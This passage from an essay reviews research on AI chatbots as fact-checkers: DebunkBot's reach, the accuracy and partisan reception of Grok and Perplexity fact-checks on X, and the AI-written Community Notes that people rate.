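Distrust would also protect people from a chatbot that misleads them. If a warning also reduced the influence of slanted answers by 28%, the g of a harmful loop would fall from 0.8 to 0.58, and its long-run skew from 5 points to 2.4. On these numbers, general distrust of chatbots does far more good in a harmful loop than harm in a good one. But DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the warning only on corrections, and accusations of bias are seldom aimed at all chatbots. A politician will attack the ones that contradict him, and his supporters may then discount an accurate chatbot while still trusting one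 that is slanted in their favour.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

In all these experiments, researchers recruited the participants and chose what the chatbot would do. Outside experiments, people have to start the conversation themselves. DebunkBot, the public version of the chatbot from the 2024 experiments, had attracted more than 100,000 visitors by 2025, according to Pioneers of AI's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?*. That is a lot for a research project but far fewer than the number of people who believe a conspiracy theory. If one believer in 20 had a conversation that lowered their belief by 13 points, average belief among all believers would fall by about two thirds of a point.

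Far more people ask for fact-checks on X, where users have been able to tag Grok in a public reply and ask whether a post is true since March 2025. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million such English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025.

Grok's verdicts are useful but unreliable. On a sample of 100 posts, they matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) reports figures of 57.9% and 59.3% for a later version of the study with 188 posts. Grok may therefore agree with a professional fact-checker nearly as often as another professional would, but this is a weak standard because professionals disagree so often. Fact-checking breaking news is even harder, as DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking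 amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this didn't happen with Perplexity. Republicans are also more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity. Of the posts that both bots rated, 13.6% were rated true by one and false by the other. If each party trusts only the bot it prefers, corrections on such posts will push the parties further apart.

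It is less clear that the answers reach people who need them. Someone who types "is this true?" under a post usually has doubts already. Some people have already made up their minds and want to embarrass the person who posted. When Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests, it labeled 24% as rhetorical or as not containing a question. Earlier research cited in *Request a Note* (2025) also found that people prefer to challenge posts from the other party.

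In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the feature's first three months. Grok's public replies typically reached small audiences, so they seldom corrected anyone except the person who asked. About 77% of users appeared only once in the sample. The true share of one-time users must be lower, because the sample will have missed other questions from some of these users.

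Wack and Warren's main finding is that people who ask Grok to check a post are about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something false, so correction also has to include confirming accurate claims. They collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and looked at the 19,042 posts that Grok had judged either true or false. Grok had judged 51.4% of them true. A second model, from Perplexity, agreed with 84% of a sample of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones, so the even split isn't just a result of how Grok judges posts.

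A chatbot can therefore move people towards the truth by confirming true claims as well as by debunking false ones. This is another reason to test chatbots on true claims that sound unlikely. It is also a problem for any remedy that only teaches people to doubt. But confirmations need evidence too, and only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

### Notes that a model writes and people approve

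Community Notes, X's correction system, reaches people who haven't asked for a correction. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A note appears publicly under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. In research cited by the system's developers, reposts of a misleading post dropped by 46% after a note appeared.

The weakness of Community Notes is that they cover few posts. Only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok about in Wack and Warren's sample carried a visible note. X's rules also prevent notes that confirm a post from being shown. Contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts users had asked about, and ordinary readers saw none of them.

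Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes, while people still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had proposed this division of labour a few months earlier. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on the system at Grok's developer, and their 2026 paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, reports that the company's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes X displayed in June 2026. The number of notes displayed per day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived.

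Most of the notes from the company's writer seem to add to the total rather than replace other notes. For every 100 notes that X displayed before, it now displays 186. If 52% of these come from the company's writer, that leaves 89 from everyone else. Other writers may therefore be contributing about a tenth less than before, although the two figures come from slightly different months. Miller and colleagues also found that 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human-written note. They take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI's version, but it could also mean that no volunteer would have written about those posts.

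The AI writer finds posts partly through the questions that users put to Grok. This partly solves the problem of who asks, because one sceptic's "is this true?" can now lead to a note that believers also see. The process is still slow, because posts in the largest of the writer's four feeds were typically three hours old, and many people will have seen a post by then.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) independently tested the quality of AI notes by running their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes, labeled as AI-written, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. But X had made the AI wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings instead, politically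 neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a 100-point scale. Left-leaning raters favored the AI's notes by a similar margin, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

These ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. The company trains its writer to predict which notes raters will accept, and the writer deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. Because opponents must agree on a note, it is hard for one side to push through a slanted one. But an accurate note may never appear if one side rejects it, and this often happens on the subjects where people most need correcting.
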